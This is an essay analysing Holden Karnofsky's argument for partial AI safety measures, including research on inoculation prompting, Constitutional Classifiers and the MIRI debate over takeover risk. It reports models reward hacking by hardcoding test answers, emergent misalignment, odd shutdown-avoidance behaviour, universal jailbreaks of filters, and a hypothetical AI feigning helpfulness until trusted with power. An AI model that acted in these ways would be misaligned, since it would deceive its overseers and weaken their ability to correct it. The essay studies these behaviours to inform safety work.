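# Holden Karnofsky's case for partial measures in AI safety

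## What Karnofsky said on the podcast

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the work goes into alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and people in the field disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some want governments to halt or sharply restrict AI development. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the AI company Anthropic in early 2025, has argued that companies should also take many partial measures, meaning steps that lower the risk somewhat and that a company can take while still competing.

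Karnofsky made the case in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview of more than four and a half hours with the host Rob Wiblin. They recorded it on 25 and 28 July 2025, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good with their careers, released it on 30 October.

Karnofsky came to AI from philanthropy. In 2007 he cofounded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save lives most cheaply. He then cofounded Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which had directed more than $4 billion in grants by the time of the interview. He led it for seven years, and for four of those he also sat on the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In 2023 he narrowed his work to AI (Wiblin and Harris, 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*).

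Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier AI company, meaning that its models are among the most capable in the world. Karnofsky's job there was to advise it on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. Much of this work was on its responsible scaling policy. Such a policy is a company's published statement of which safeguards it will have in place when its models reach given capabilities. In his simplified example, if a model can help a random person make a bioweapon, the company will try to make its safeguards hard to get around. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

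### His words and the packaging

The phrase "dozens of opportunities" comes from 80,000 Hours. In the transcript, Karnofsky uses the word "dozen" only to refer to an AI company's few dozen best researchers. 80,000 Hours has also changed the episode's title. The podcast feed listed it as *Holden Karnofsky on unexploited opportunities to make AI safer* (2025). One version of the web page was headed *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, and another dropped "amazing" and described the opportunities as "lying on the table".

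The count of 39 projects also comes from the episode's introduction, and Wiblin repeated it when he posted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum. Karnofsky gave no total. He quickly went through a list of things he happened to know about from working at an AI company, and warned that it was neither exhaustive nor a ranking.

In its summary, 80,000 Hours writes that Karnofsky puts "roughly 50/50 odds" on a good outcome even if humanity stays reckless. He actually said that we will "probably" get a happy ending even if we do a horrible job, which is, if anything, a little more hopeful than even odds. He called this a subjective guess.

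### The argument

Karnofsky's model for partial measures in AI safety is the campaign for cage-free eggs. When Open Philanthropy took up farm animal welfare, many advocates were handing out leaflets for veganism or hoping for a legal ban on factory farming. Lewis Bollard, whom the foundation hired, thought they would make more progress with companies. Advocates funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters outside a building could be enough, and once some firms had signed, others followed. Karnofsky put adherence to the pledges at about 50%, "maybe more", and still called this the foundation's most successful programme. This is the passage from his interview that 80,000 Hours chose for its *2025 Highlight-o-thon* (2025).

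Karnofsky said the campaign worked because the change was cheap for the companies and helped the animals more than trivially. He thought something "similar but not identical" could work in AI. AI companies are bigger than grocers and more willing to ignore a protest, and he expected more of the work to be figuring out what to ask for.

Carried over to AI, the argument rests on four premises. Karnofsky never set them out as a list, but all four are in the interview:

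1. Many measures that would make AI safer are cheap, or engineers can make them cheap.
2. Companies will adopt these measures, or governments will later require them.
3. Each measure lowers the risk of catastrophe by some amount.
4. Anyone who refuses the measures while waiting for a complete solution throws that gain away.

Karnofsky spoke of "a long list of possibilities" for things companies could do without losing the race. People in the field use "safety tax" to mean what a company gives up in money, staff time or speed to make its AI safer. Karnofsky did not think most good ideas start with a low tax. He compared them to solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal. He liked working inside a company because he could try a half-formed idea, find the many ways it broke, and fix them until the tax was low. This makes the premise harder to test.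 A measure with a high tax today does not refute it, since somebody may still lower the tax, and nobody knows how low the tax could get for a measure that no company has tried to build.

He saw several ways for a measure to spread. Companies copy what already works elsewhere. They also compete for staff, and many of the people they want to hire care about safety, so a reputation for carelessness makes recruiting harder. Journalists can publicize how companies compare, and regulators can borrow practices that companies have already developed. Wiblin offered xAI as a counterexample: its chatbot Grok had called itself Hitler that summer, the press had covered it, and the company kept hiring. Karnofsky replied that even xAI had a published safety policy. He did not want to live in a world where the leading companies do a fair amount and the laggards do less, but he said it could still be much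 safer than one where nobody had tried. He also allowed for expensive measures that no company would adopt voluntarily, so long as somebody develops them in the hope of regulation.

Karnofsky considers a small reduction in risk an excellent return on a small effort. He disagrees on this with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who expect alignment to be so hard that small improvements leave the odds unchanged.

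Karnofsky thought it a shame to wait and pass up easy gains "because you're going for the home run". Part of his reasoning was that if the political will for strict rules does arrive, lawmakers will start from whatever companies are already doing, so it helps to have raised that baseline beforehand. He also said that people trying to bring about an ambitious international regime are doing something good and that he hopes they succeed. In his view the two kinds of work help each other: modest measures produce evidence about what AI systems do, which might change minds in government, and public alarm makes companies more willing to take modest measures. His claim that waiting is wasteful depends on this, because if small steps used up the people or political attention that a larger remedy needs, taking them would have a drawback that his argument leaves out.

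### What he conceded

Karnofsky argued for partial measures even though he thought the world was handling AI badly. When Wiblin asked how far the world was from a rational response to advanced AI, Karnofsky answered, on a scale from 0 to 10, "Probably pretty close to a 0." With most technologies, he is happy to build first and fix problems as they appear. He makes an exception for AI because he thinks people may be about to create the second species ever able to invent its own technology and transform the world, and because the companies doing it are racing for money.

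He also said that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause AI development, then let a developer proceed only if it had a very strong argument that its system was safe. He does not expect this to happen, because he thinks most of the people building AI don't want to slow down.

As far as Karnofsky can tell, there is no way to reach a low level of risk without government playing an important part, and he did not present company measures as a replacement for law. He considers the science of making AI safe immature, and thinks real assurance would require everyone to leave the race and follow the same rules. For measures that companies can easily adopt, he said "the goal is to make the situation better", as opposed to making it good, and people who work on them have to be comfortable with that.

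Karnofsky's last concession, a strange one from someone urging people to take jobs in the field, was that safety work meant to improve the very long-run future has only slightly better than even odds of doing good. Wiblin had suggested that a well-chosen safety project might now be 60% likely to do good and 40% likely to be neutral or harmful. Karnofsky thought that too confident for long-run work and put the odds at "worse than 51/49". A promising alignment technique, for example, might draw people away from a better one, or persuade a company that it had solved a problem it had not. It might also work perfectly and give a would-be dictator an obedient AI. He allowed that 60/40 was more reasonable for projects with a nearer and smaller goal.

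This doubt is partly compatible with the claim that each measure lowers the risk, because a measure can make an AI takeover less likely and still, through some side effect, leave the far future worse. But the doubt does mean that partial measures help only on average, and any one of them might not. When Wiblin asked whether doubling all safety work would also be close to a coin toss, Karnofsky said no, because the errors of many projects partly cancel.

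Suppose every project is equally important, has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of harming, and succeeds or fails independently of the rest. With 100 projects, the helpful ones outnumber the harmful ones about 54% of the time, and with 10,000, about 98% of the time. The weakest assumption is independence. If safety work tends to do harm in one common way, for instance by making companies more confident about releasing powerful models, then adding projects multiplies the error, and averaging does little to reduce the risk.

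### From 2016 to 2025

Karnofsky's enthusiasm for concrete projects is fairly new. He said that around 2016 he believed the most important events in human history might be close, but he had almost nothing to recommend that anyone do about them. People could theorise about alignment, though AI systems weren't yet capable enough for interesting experiments, or they could try to persuade others to worry. It was hard to tell whether either approach was working. When he later wrote a series of blog posts arguing that this might be the most important century, he titled one "Call to vigilance" because he had no action to recommend.

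By 2023 he had something to offer. His essay *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* drew a distinction between a plan and a playbook. A plan is what you need when you will certainly fail unless several particular things go right, as in starting a company. Karnofsky did not think AI was like that. He saw a real, though not good enough, chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field grew no further, and so he proposed a set of plays, any of which might improve the odds:

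- **Alignment research.** Modest progress might be enough for the first systems of roughly human ability, and one convincing demonstration of a deceptive AI would strengthen the case for rules.
- **Standards and monitoring.** Even a voluntary standard with loopholes would make it more awkward for a company to release a model it could not show to be safe, and governments like to copy what is already in use.
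- **A successful and careful AI company.** It could pay for safety research and try out practices for others to imitate. He called this the "trickiest and highest-downside" item on the list.
- **Information security.** A handful of very good specialists could make it difficult for a foreign state to steal a finished system.

He chose these because some success with each would help a little, even if the others went badly. This reasoning is already most of the 2025 argument. The essay also suggests that safety standards might spread the way the animal welfare pledges had.

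By 2025, the work itself had changed. Karnofsky now talked about "well-scoped object-level work", meaning safety projects with a clear goal and a way to tell whether they worked. AI models were now capable enough to misbehave in interesting ways but too weak and unreliable to hide it well. Researchers could change something in training and measure whether a model cheated less on its tasks, though he granted that the model might only have learned to hide its cheating. He had once been rather negative about alignment research and expected little from Open Philanthropy's grants for it, but now he wanted to "shovel people into it". His list had also grown well beyond the four plays to include the welfare of AI systems, people's attachments to chatbots, and stockpiles of protective masks.

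Karnofsky found governments much less interested in regulating AI than they had seemed in 2023, and he had lost some of his faith in unusual corporate structures as a way to restrain AI companies. The turn towards cheap company measures came partly from these disappointments and partly from better experiments.

### His stake in Anthropic

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. He has been open about this for years, and the 2023 *Playbook* notes that she owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In the July 2025 interview, Wiblin put the family's stake in the tens and conceivably the hundreds of millions of dollars. That estimate is probably far too low by now. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* in October 2026, and d'Ancona (2026) wrote of a "trillion-dollar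 IPO" in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*.

Wiblin, the interviewer, disclosed at the start that Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky used to run, was the largest donor to 80,000 Hours. He still went on to ask about the money directly.

Karnofsky called the concern "totally legitimate". He said that he has never cared much about money, but that he does not expect anyone to believe him. "I don't think people should trust me in general," he said, and he said the same of everyone who works at an AI company. He advised listeners to ask what a speaker knows that they do not, and what might bias the speaker's judgement. He added that he would have had the same conflict anywhere, and that he could not have given a nonprofit the neutrality that is its chief advantage.

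The conflict of interest affects some of his claims more than others. His support for a pause runs against his family's interest, although someone who expects no pause risks little by supporting one. The conflict most affects his claim that people worried about AI can do good by helping a careful company stay at the frontier, which outsiders have few ways to test. Cheap measures are easier to judge because anyone can check which ones AI companies have adopted and, in some cases, what they cost.

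## The cheap measures he listed and what became of them

Karnofsky's first two premises, on cost and adoption, are the easiest to check against events. Researchers have published a good deal since July 2025 about some of the measures he named.

The list he ran through for 80,000 Hours covers roughly seven areas:

| Area | Examples from his list |
|---|---|
| Alignment research | Find training methods that reduce cheating; build deliberately bad models to study; train AIs to do alignment research |
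| Evaluations | Find out whether a model can pretend to be less capable than it is |
| Safeguards against misuse | Stop models from helping people build biological or chemical weapons |
| Security | Protect models against theft and tampering |
| Published rules for model behaviour | Decide when a model should obey its user, and when it should protect the user's long-term interests |
| Welfare of AI systems, and people's ties to them | Let a model end a conversation; track how many people say they love an AI |
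| Biosecurity | Develop and stockpile very good masks |

An AI company could adopt and pay for only some of these measures. Masks are mostly a job for people outside AI companies, and an evaluation lowers the risk only if somebody acts on the result. The premise about cost fits best where a company changes its own models or products. Karnofsky described two such changes in the interview, a training method for models that cheat and a filter for dangerous requests.

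### Permitting the cheating during training

Reward hacking is when an AI gets a high training score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In Karnofsky's example, someone asks a model for an app, and the model writes the expected answers into the code so that the app appears to work. The obvious remedy is better tests, but tests that no model can cheat are hard to write. Karnofsky mentioned another remedy, which "apparently somewhat works". The developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is fine, then tells it the opposite in real use.

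Two groups published experiments on this idea in October 2025, and both called it inoculation prompting. They were partly concerned about emergent misalignment. A model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes starts to misbehave in unrelated ways, like expressing hostility to humans.

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a given answer more likely after a given request. If the request is normal and the answer is a cheat, the model learns to cheat on normal requests. The developer can instead add a sentence to the request that asks for the cheat. The same answer now follows instructions, and the model may already consider it fairly likely, so training has less to correct. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that the method works because a less surprising answer puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in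 general. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) offers a similar account, in which the added sentence ties the bad behaviour to a cue that is absent in normal use.

Tan and colleagues first tested the method on a harmless case, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to every example. Without the instruction, the model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and peculiar tastes in art and music. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases. It did not remove the narrow habits, so the model trained on insecure code, for example, still wrote insecure code.

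Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to reduce the cheating itself. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen 2, a small open model, on programming problems in which every sample answer was a cheat that passed only the visible test. They then checked the model's new programs against two hidden tests as well. Training with any of their four instructions to cheat led to less cheating afterwards than training without them. With two of the instructions, the model also solved more problems correctly than before training, probably because it still learned format and syntax from the bad examples.

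They had similar success in three other settings. One model had learned to rate restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned ambiance, another to agree with a user's wrong sums, and a third to write abusive replies on Reddit. The wording mattered a lot. In the experiment with sums, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the effect. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Qwen 2 was an exception, since none of the instructions made it cheat before training but they still worked. This is some evidence against the theory that the method works by making the answer unsurprising.

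Wichers and colleagues also tested half of Karnofsky's proposal separately. They trained models on the bad examples as usual, then told them to behave well. This helped much less, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving models permission to behave badly during training.

Both groups fine-tuned models on ready-made answers, but reward hacking usually arises in reinforcement learning, where the model tries things and training reinforces whatever scores well. Later in 2025, Anthropic studied reward hacking in that setting, using environments from the training of a real product, Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a research note by one of the people who introduced the technique, Anthropic found that inoculation can prevent the misalignment that results from naturally occurring reward hacking. But when the note's author fine-tuned models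 on more realistic cheats, simple instructions no longer prevented misalignment, and only wording close to the prompt that had generated the cheats did.

The results from 2026 are mixed too. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time during training, but almost never after the researchers removed the instruction. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), inoculated models that had learned to cheat scored about as well on alignment tests as models that had never learned to. The same researchers tried to get this benefit by training a model on documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model consistently said so, even in debate, but this did not protect it from emergent misalignment.

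Some of the method's success may be an artefact. A model trained with an unusual sentence in every prompt may tie everything it learns to that sentence, and then seem free of the unwanted behaviour only because the sentence is missing when it is tested. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, published in February 2026, raises this problem and repeats several of the original experiments to examine it. Wichers and colleagues had partly guarded against it by testing irrelevant instructions, such as one not to use a particular programming language, and found that these worked far worse.

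A related worry is that the bad behaviour remains and the right prompt can trigger it. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could bring back the broader misalignment, although they had never used that sentence in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment in this way. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when asked to.

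The method takes little effort beyond the research needed to find a sentence that works when added to the training prompts. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the main task when they used it on data that contained no cheating. But a developer has to know which bad habit to expect, so Karnofsky's "somewhat works" is still a fair description.

Other changes to training have been about as simple. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the exercises meant to make it harmless were plain conversations without software tools. Anthropic later added tools that didn't help with the request, and varied the instructions. This substantially reduced harmful behaviour in tests where the model acted as an agent.

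### Filters for dangerous requests

Constitutional Classifiers are a better test of whether a measure gets cheaper, because Anthropic has published the cost of two generations of them. They are AI models that monitor a conversation and block it if it turns to something like making a chemical weapon. Anthropic first writes rules about what is allowed. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then helps generate many sample conversations, both allowed and forbidden, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

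*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a filter against jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of the first version, meaning a single method of getting detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours of attempts. But this version refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical one and tested it with 10,000 machine-written attacks. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

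Anthropic then let the public try to break the filter for a week in February 2025. Four entrants got answers to all eight test questions, one with a universal jailbreak. A skilled and patient person can still get past a filter that stops about 95% of automated attacks.

This was the situation when Karnofsky gave his interview. An extra 23.7% is a heavy safety tax for a company that spends so much on computing. He said that it takes a good amount of effort to make something like this work at all, and "even more effort" to make it cheap enough for other companies to adopt. He had this progression in mind when he compared safety measures to solar power.

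In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported the result of that further effort in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first used a classifier that read each answer together with the question behind it. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but raised the filter's cost by half. They then put a smaller classifier in front, which checked everything and passed only about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

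The last step was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe. A language model produces long lists of numbers at every step as it writes, and the probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. Because the model has already produced the numbers, the probe adds almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of conversations to the full classifier. The finished filter uses 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run a model like Claude Opus 4.

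The fall from 23.7% to 1% slightly overstates the saving. The first figure is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second is for a larger model, and any filter adds a smaller percentage to a larger model's compute. But the 3.5% figure compares one filter with another, so most of the saving is real.

Refusals fell much less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05% of harmless queries, but the 0.38% comes from the small 2025 sample. Cunningham and colleagues measured the previous generation for their own comparison and found that it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Two of their intermediate designs refused even fewer queries than the final one.

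The filter that uses less compute also seems to be the stronger one. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the intermediate two-stage design, so not finding one in a bounty programme is only weak evidence that none exists.

Karnofsky's prediction about running costs came true within six months. He was well placed to make it, since he worked at the company building the filter and chose the example himself, and Cunningham and colleagues thank him for feedback on their paper. The filters show that the cost of a safety measure can fall a long way, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens, because measures that stay expensive are less likely to be written up.

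The tax also includes development costs. The 2026 paper has 29 authors, and Sharma and colleagues left out certain details to keep the system secure, so another company would have to repeat some of the work. In this case, even a company that wants its safety measures to spread has a good reason not to explain them fully.

### How measures spread

Karnofsky expects rivals to copy cheap measures and to compete for staff who care about safety. A company can also publish what it learns about its models, which helps even if no rival changes anything. He said many of Anthropic's best people came because they wanted to work on safety, and this advantage in talent gives the company some slack to devote to safety measures. When Wiblin suggested that fiercer competition might use up that slack, Karnofsky called it "a very strong possibility".

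Karnofsky models his approach on the cage-free egg campaign, though he concedes that AI companies are more willing to ignore a protest. The two cases differ in other ways. Cage-free eggs already existed when campaigners asked grocers to buy them, whereas Anthropic had to spend at least a year making its filter practical. Inspectors can see whether hens are in cages. Outsiders can test a filter by attacking it, but they cannot see which sentences a company put in its training prompts. If companies keep only about half of their pledges, as Karnofsky estimated, the hens covered by those they keep are still better off. But half the AI industry behaving well might bring much less than half the benefit if one careless company can cause a catastrophe.

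Karnofsky credits Anthropic's responsible scaling policy for the filter, and Sharma and colleagues likewise describe their work as part of the company's commitments under that policy. Protest had little to do with it. Karnofsky also said that Anthropic's security team got more staff after telling the company it could not otherwise meet the policy's requirements.

These policies are the best evidence that measures spread from one company to another. How they spread is fairly clear, because Karnofsky and METR promoted the idea to companies in 2023. Two years later, Wiblin described it as perhaps the dominant framework, in use at almost all AI companies. But what the companies adopted was a type of document, and Karnofsky complained that some had filled theirs with promises that made no sense.

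It is harder to tell who copied whom with technical measures. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a cheap first filter, which picks out conversations about biology and sends them to a more expensive one. OpenAI had described its system in 2025, before Anthropic published its own two-stage design. Perhaps one company learned from the other, or perhaps both thought of an obvious way to save money. Inoculation prompting is an example of how easily two groups can arrive at the same idea separately. Wichers and colleagues discovered that Tan's group was already testing it, and adopted that group's name for it.

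Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer, is the most widely adopted safety technique. Karnofsky offers it as an example of a safety measure that became cheap and popular, but acknowledges that some people see it as a commercial innovation that makes AI more useful, not safer. Companies would have adopted it anyway, so its popularity doesn't show what they will do when a measure helps only with safety. Their use of weapons filters is better evidence, because most customers gain nothing from the filters.

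Karnofsky said in July 2025 that most of the AI regulation passed or in prospect at the time borrowed heavily from the scaling policies. The laws that followed fit this fairly well. California's SB 53, signed that September, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December, is similar. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July, also asks developers of the most capable models for a safety framework. Companies had been writing such documents since 2023, so lawmakers very probably borrowed the form from them. But SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the developer, so a reluctant company has to publish a plan but can leave out the filters and training methods that others have made easy to adopt.

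## Whether partial progress lowers the risk of catastrophe

Even a measure that takes little effort and that every company adopts may not make anyone safer. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky said that some people think "a partial victory is worth nothing in AI", and that he had never understood why any argument for this deserved even a 50% probability. He could not see how the world would remain as dangerous if companies gave an AI less reason to scheme, monitored it more closely and collected more data on what it does. The two main arguments that it might are that the chance of success barely rises until most of the safety work is done, and that a single careless company can undo what the others achieve.

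### The logistic success curve

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on alignment for two decades. In an April Fools' Day essay in 2022, he wrote that humanity was near the bottom of the "logistic success curve". Let x stand for the progress of safety work, minus the difficulty of the problem. The chance of success is then

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

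This gives an S-shaped curve with slope p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 where p is 50% and about 0.01 where p is 1%, so a small step is worth 25 times as much in the middle as near the bottom. A full unit of progress multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7:

| Chance before | Chance after one unit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.02 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
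| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |

Nobody has measured such a curve, and x has no natural unit. But the formula does show that the dispute is largely about where we start. Two people can agree on how much a filter adds to x and still disagree about whether it was worth building, because one thinks we start at 50% and the other at 1%.

Karnofsky described the view he rejected as one where the chance of success doesn't rise at all until you pass a critical threshold, "then it goes boom". A logistic curve has no such threshold. Every unit of progress raises the chance a little, and the early units are as necessary as the later ones. Getting from a 1% to a 50% chance takes 4.6 units, so a pessimist has good reason to want a lot of partial progress, even if no single piece is worth much.

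Yudkowsky values small gains more than Karnofsky's summary suggests. If people expected to fail, his essay urged them to help humanity "die with dignity", and he measured dignity by the log-odds of survival, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is x. On that scale the curve is a straight line, and doubling any tiny chance adds about one bit of dignity. He joked that doubling our chances would take them from 0% to 0%, evidently because he was rounding, but he still wanted people to try.

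However, the same gain in log-odds saves more lives in expectation when the odds of survival are closer to even. A one-unit gain raises the chance of survival about 14 times as much when that chance starts at 50% as when it starts at 1%. Yudkowsky seems to accept this, since he wrote that he had worked hardest when the odds looked closer to even and had since eased off a little.

Someone who doesn't know where we are on the curve can average over the possibilities. If they think a 1% start and a 50% start are equally likely, a unit of progress gains about 12 percentage points on average, nearly all of it from the 50% start. If they give the 50% start only a one in ten chance, the average gain is still almost 4 points. Yudkowsky warns against pretending that bad news is false because your plan only works if it is. Averaging avoids that mistake as long as people give the 50% start the probability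 they actually believe it has, which for Yudkowsky would be very low.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares start so low

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, explain their reasons in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). In its essay *The Problem*, MIRI reports that its research leadership puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

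Partial measures could still help even if that figure is right, since one more unit of progress would raise a 10% chance of survival to 23%. The reasons behind the figure are a stronger objection to partial measures, because they suggest that much current safety work adds little or nothing to x.

One reason is that an AI can't finish a months-long project in a world full of surprises unless it keeps aiming at an outcome and finds its way around whatever comes up. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that constantly changes its tactics but never stops trying to win. An AI like this acting in the wider world would treat shutdown or retraining as an obstacle. It would also try to get money, computing power and influence, because they would help with almost any goal, even if it had no hatred of humans or instinct for survival.

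This would be less worrying if developers could choose the model's goal, but MIRI thinks they can't, because training selects for behavior and gives them little control over what the model ends up pursuing. Similarly, natural selection favored humans who left descendants, and it gave them a taste for sugar and fat that worked well until people invented junk food.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that developers cannot test their methods in the situation that matters, when an AI could actually seize power. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, they imagine testing whether a colleague called Bob should be dictator of a country by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well in the town only because his neighbours are watching and can still refuse him the job. Developers could try to trick an AI into thinking it has a chance to seize power,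 but an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one they need to worry about. On this view, a training method that works on today's models might have no effect on a superintelligence, in which case it would add nothing to x and the steepness of the curve would not matter.

Reviewers have mostly attacked the later steps of the case. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's reviewer agrees that a superintelligence indifferent to humans could probably kill everyone, but wishes the book had defended its other assumptions more fully. Lawfare's reviewer thinks the thesis depends on questions the book does not settle, including how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* questions whether there is a single threshold beyond which everything is lost, and finds no sign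 of one in our experience with AI so far.

Experience so far is weak evidence, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect little warning before the threshold. But their argument about testing shows only that tests on weaker models can't give certainty about stronger ones. Partial progress would be worthless only if those tests revealed almost nothing about stronger models, which is much harder to show. If abilities grow in small steps, developers should be able to learn something from each generation of models about the next.

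### Misaligned but not power-seeking

Karnofsky agrees that today's AIs are not aligned, but he doesn't think this puts us close to extinction. He draws on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which distinguishes AIs that are only misaligned from those that are also power-seeking. A misaligned AI might, for instance, care more about fun and less about health than its developer wanted. A power-seeking one also tries to gain control over people or resources. Karnofsky sees a huge gap between the two and suspects that Yudkowsky doesn't.

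Karnofsky's main evidence is how people behave. Many have ugly desires, and many would take over the world if they could, but they still do useful work and mostly follow the rules. He also doesn't find that more intelligent people are more single-minded. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* likewise treats goal-directedness as something like a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end and, far along it, a system that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Humans may not be very far along, but the article describes them as close enough to the dangerous end to be alarming.

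Karnofsky also thinks current training is unlikely to make AI models very ambitious. Natural selection in effect gave each human 80 years to pursue one goal by any means, and someone could spend the first 30 gathering power. AI companies mostly give a model a short task, such as writing some code, and reward the result. Someone who spent a lifetime on such tasks might learn to cheat and play office politics, but probably wouldn't come to want to rule the world. He used to expect companies to train models by telling them to make money however they liked. Short tasks have taken companies further than he expected, but he still thinks there is a high chance companies will turn to riskier training.

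MIRI replies that people who find chatbots unambitious also tend to notice that they are bad at long projects, and it thinks the two traits are connected. If so, companies will get more persistent, goal-directed models just by making them better at long projects, whatever training they use.

In July 2025, Karnofsky said that models cheated on coding tasks and sometimes did odd things to avoid shutdown, but that nobody had seen one in the wild try to move money into its own account or make a copy of itself that people couldn't switch off. He didn't think models were hiding such behavior, because they were too unreliable to do so.

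Wiblin raised a problem with the argument about short tasks. If training rewards a model for tricking people into thinking it has done a task, the model might learn to deceive them whenever it can get away with it, even though none of the tasks rewards ambition. Karnofsky conceded that nobody knows how such habits generalise.

A general habit of deception would be misalignment, but it might go no further than petty cheating. It would become power-seeking if the model worked out that it could get better grades by controlling whoever gives them. MIRI would expect this of a capable enough model.

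Karnofsky himself explained why good behaviour will become harder to interpret. He thinks an AI that wanted power might do best to be helpful and honest, and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. That was hard to believe of the erratic models of 2025, but becomes more plausible as models get more reliable. His distinction still holds, since a model can have bad aims without wanting control. But as models become more capable, their good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of which kind they are.

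### Success without dignity

Karnofsky starts from a more hopeful scenario, in which humanity handles AI badly but gets a good outcome anyway. He calls this "success without dignity", adapting Yudkowsky's phrase. He compares it to COVID, where he thinks most of the policy response was poor but vaccines arrived quickly, and to climate change, where cheap solar power may make up for years of bad policy.

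In the first of the scenario's two phases, AIs are roughly as capable as humans. Some may have bad aims, but they can't take over, and fairly simple measures are enough to get useful work out of them. In an unpublished document that Wiblin read out, Karnofsky imagined being an AI that wanted to take over the world, with three other AIs watching him and someone probing his brain with some success. He thought he would feel "pretty hopeless".

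In the second phase, AIs become far more capable than people, and humanity has to get through it with whatever the first phase produced. Karnofsky thinks that even a few months of work by human-level AIs could amount to thousands or millions of person-years. For example, a million AIs working for three months at ten times human speed would do 2.5 million person-years of work. They could study alignment, document the risks well enough to change politicians' minds, and build tools to detect dangerous AIs or enforce agreements between rivals.

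On this view, a partial measure such as monitoring only has to keep human-level AIs honest while they work out how to control a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the AIs' solution would also have to work the first time, and that people would have to trust research by AIs whose aims they couldn't verify.

Wiblin thought the scenario was unlikely because many things would have to go right. Even after solving alignment, humanity would have to avoid misuse, a power grab by a small group, and the mistreatment of AIs. If there were five such dangers and humanity had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding all five would be about a third. Karnofsky replied that cooperative AIs would help with all of them, so the dangers are not independent, and that many of the likely failures would be harmful without ending civilisation.

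Karnofsky's remark that we will "probably" get a happy ending is less firm than it sounds. His odds of "more than 50/50" applied only to the case where well-behaved AIs already hold most of the resources. In the same exchange, he said he didn't know whether a happy ending was easier to imagine than a sad one overall. Any of these estimates puts him on the steep part of the curve, which largely explains why he likes partial measures so much.

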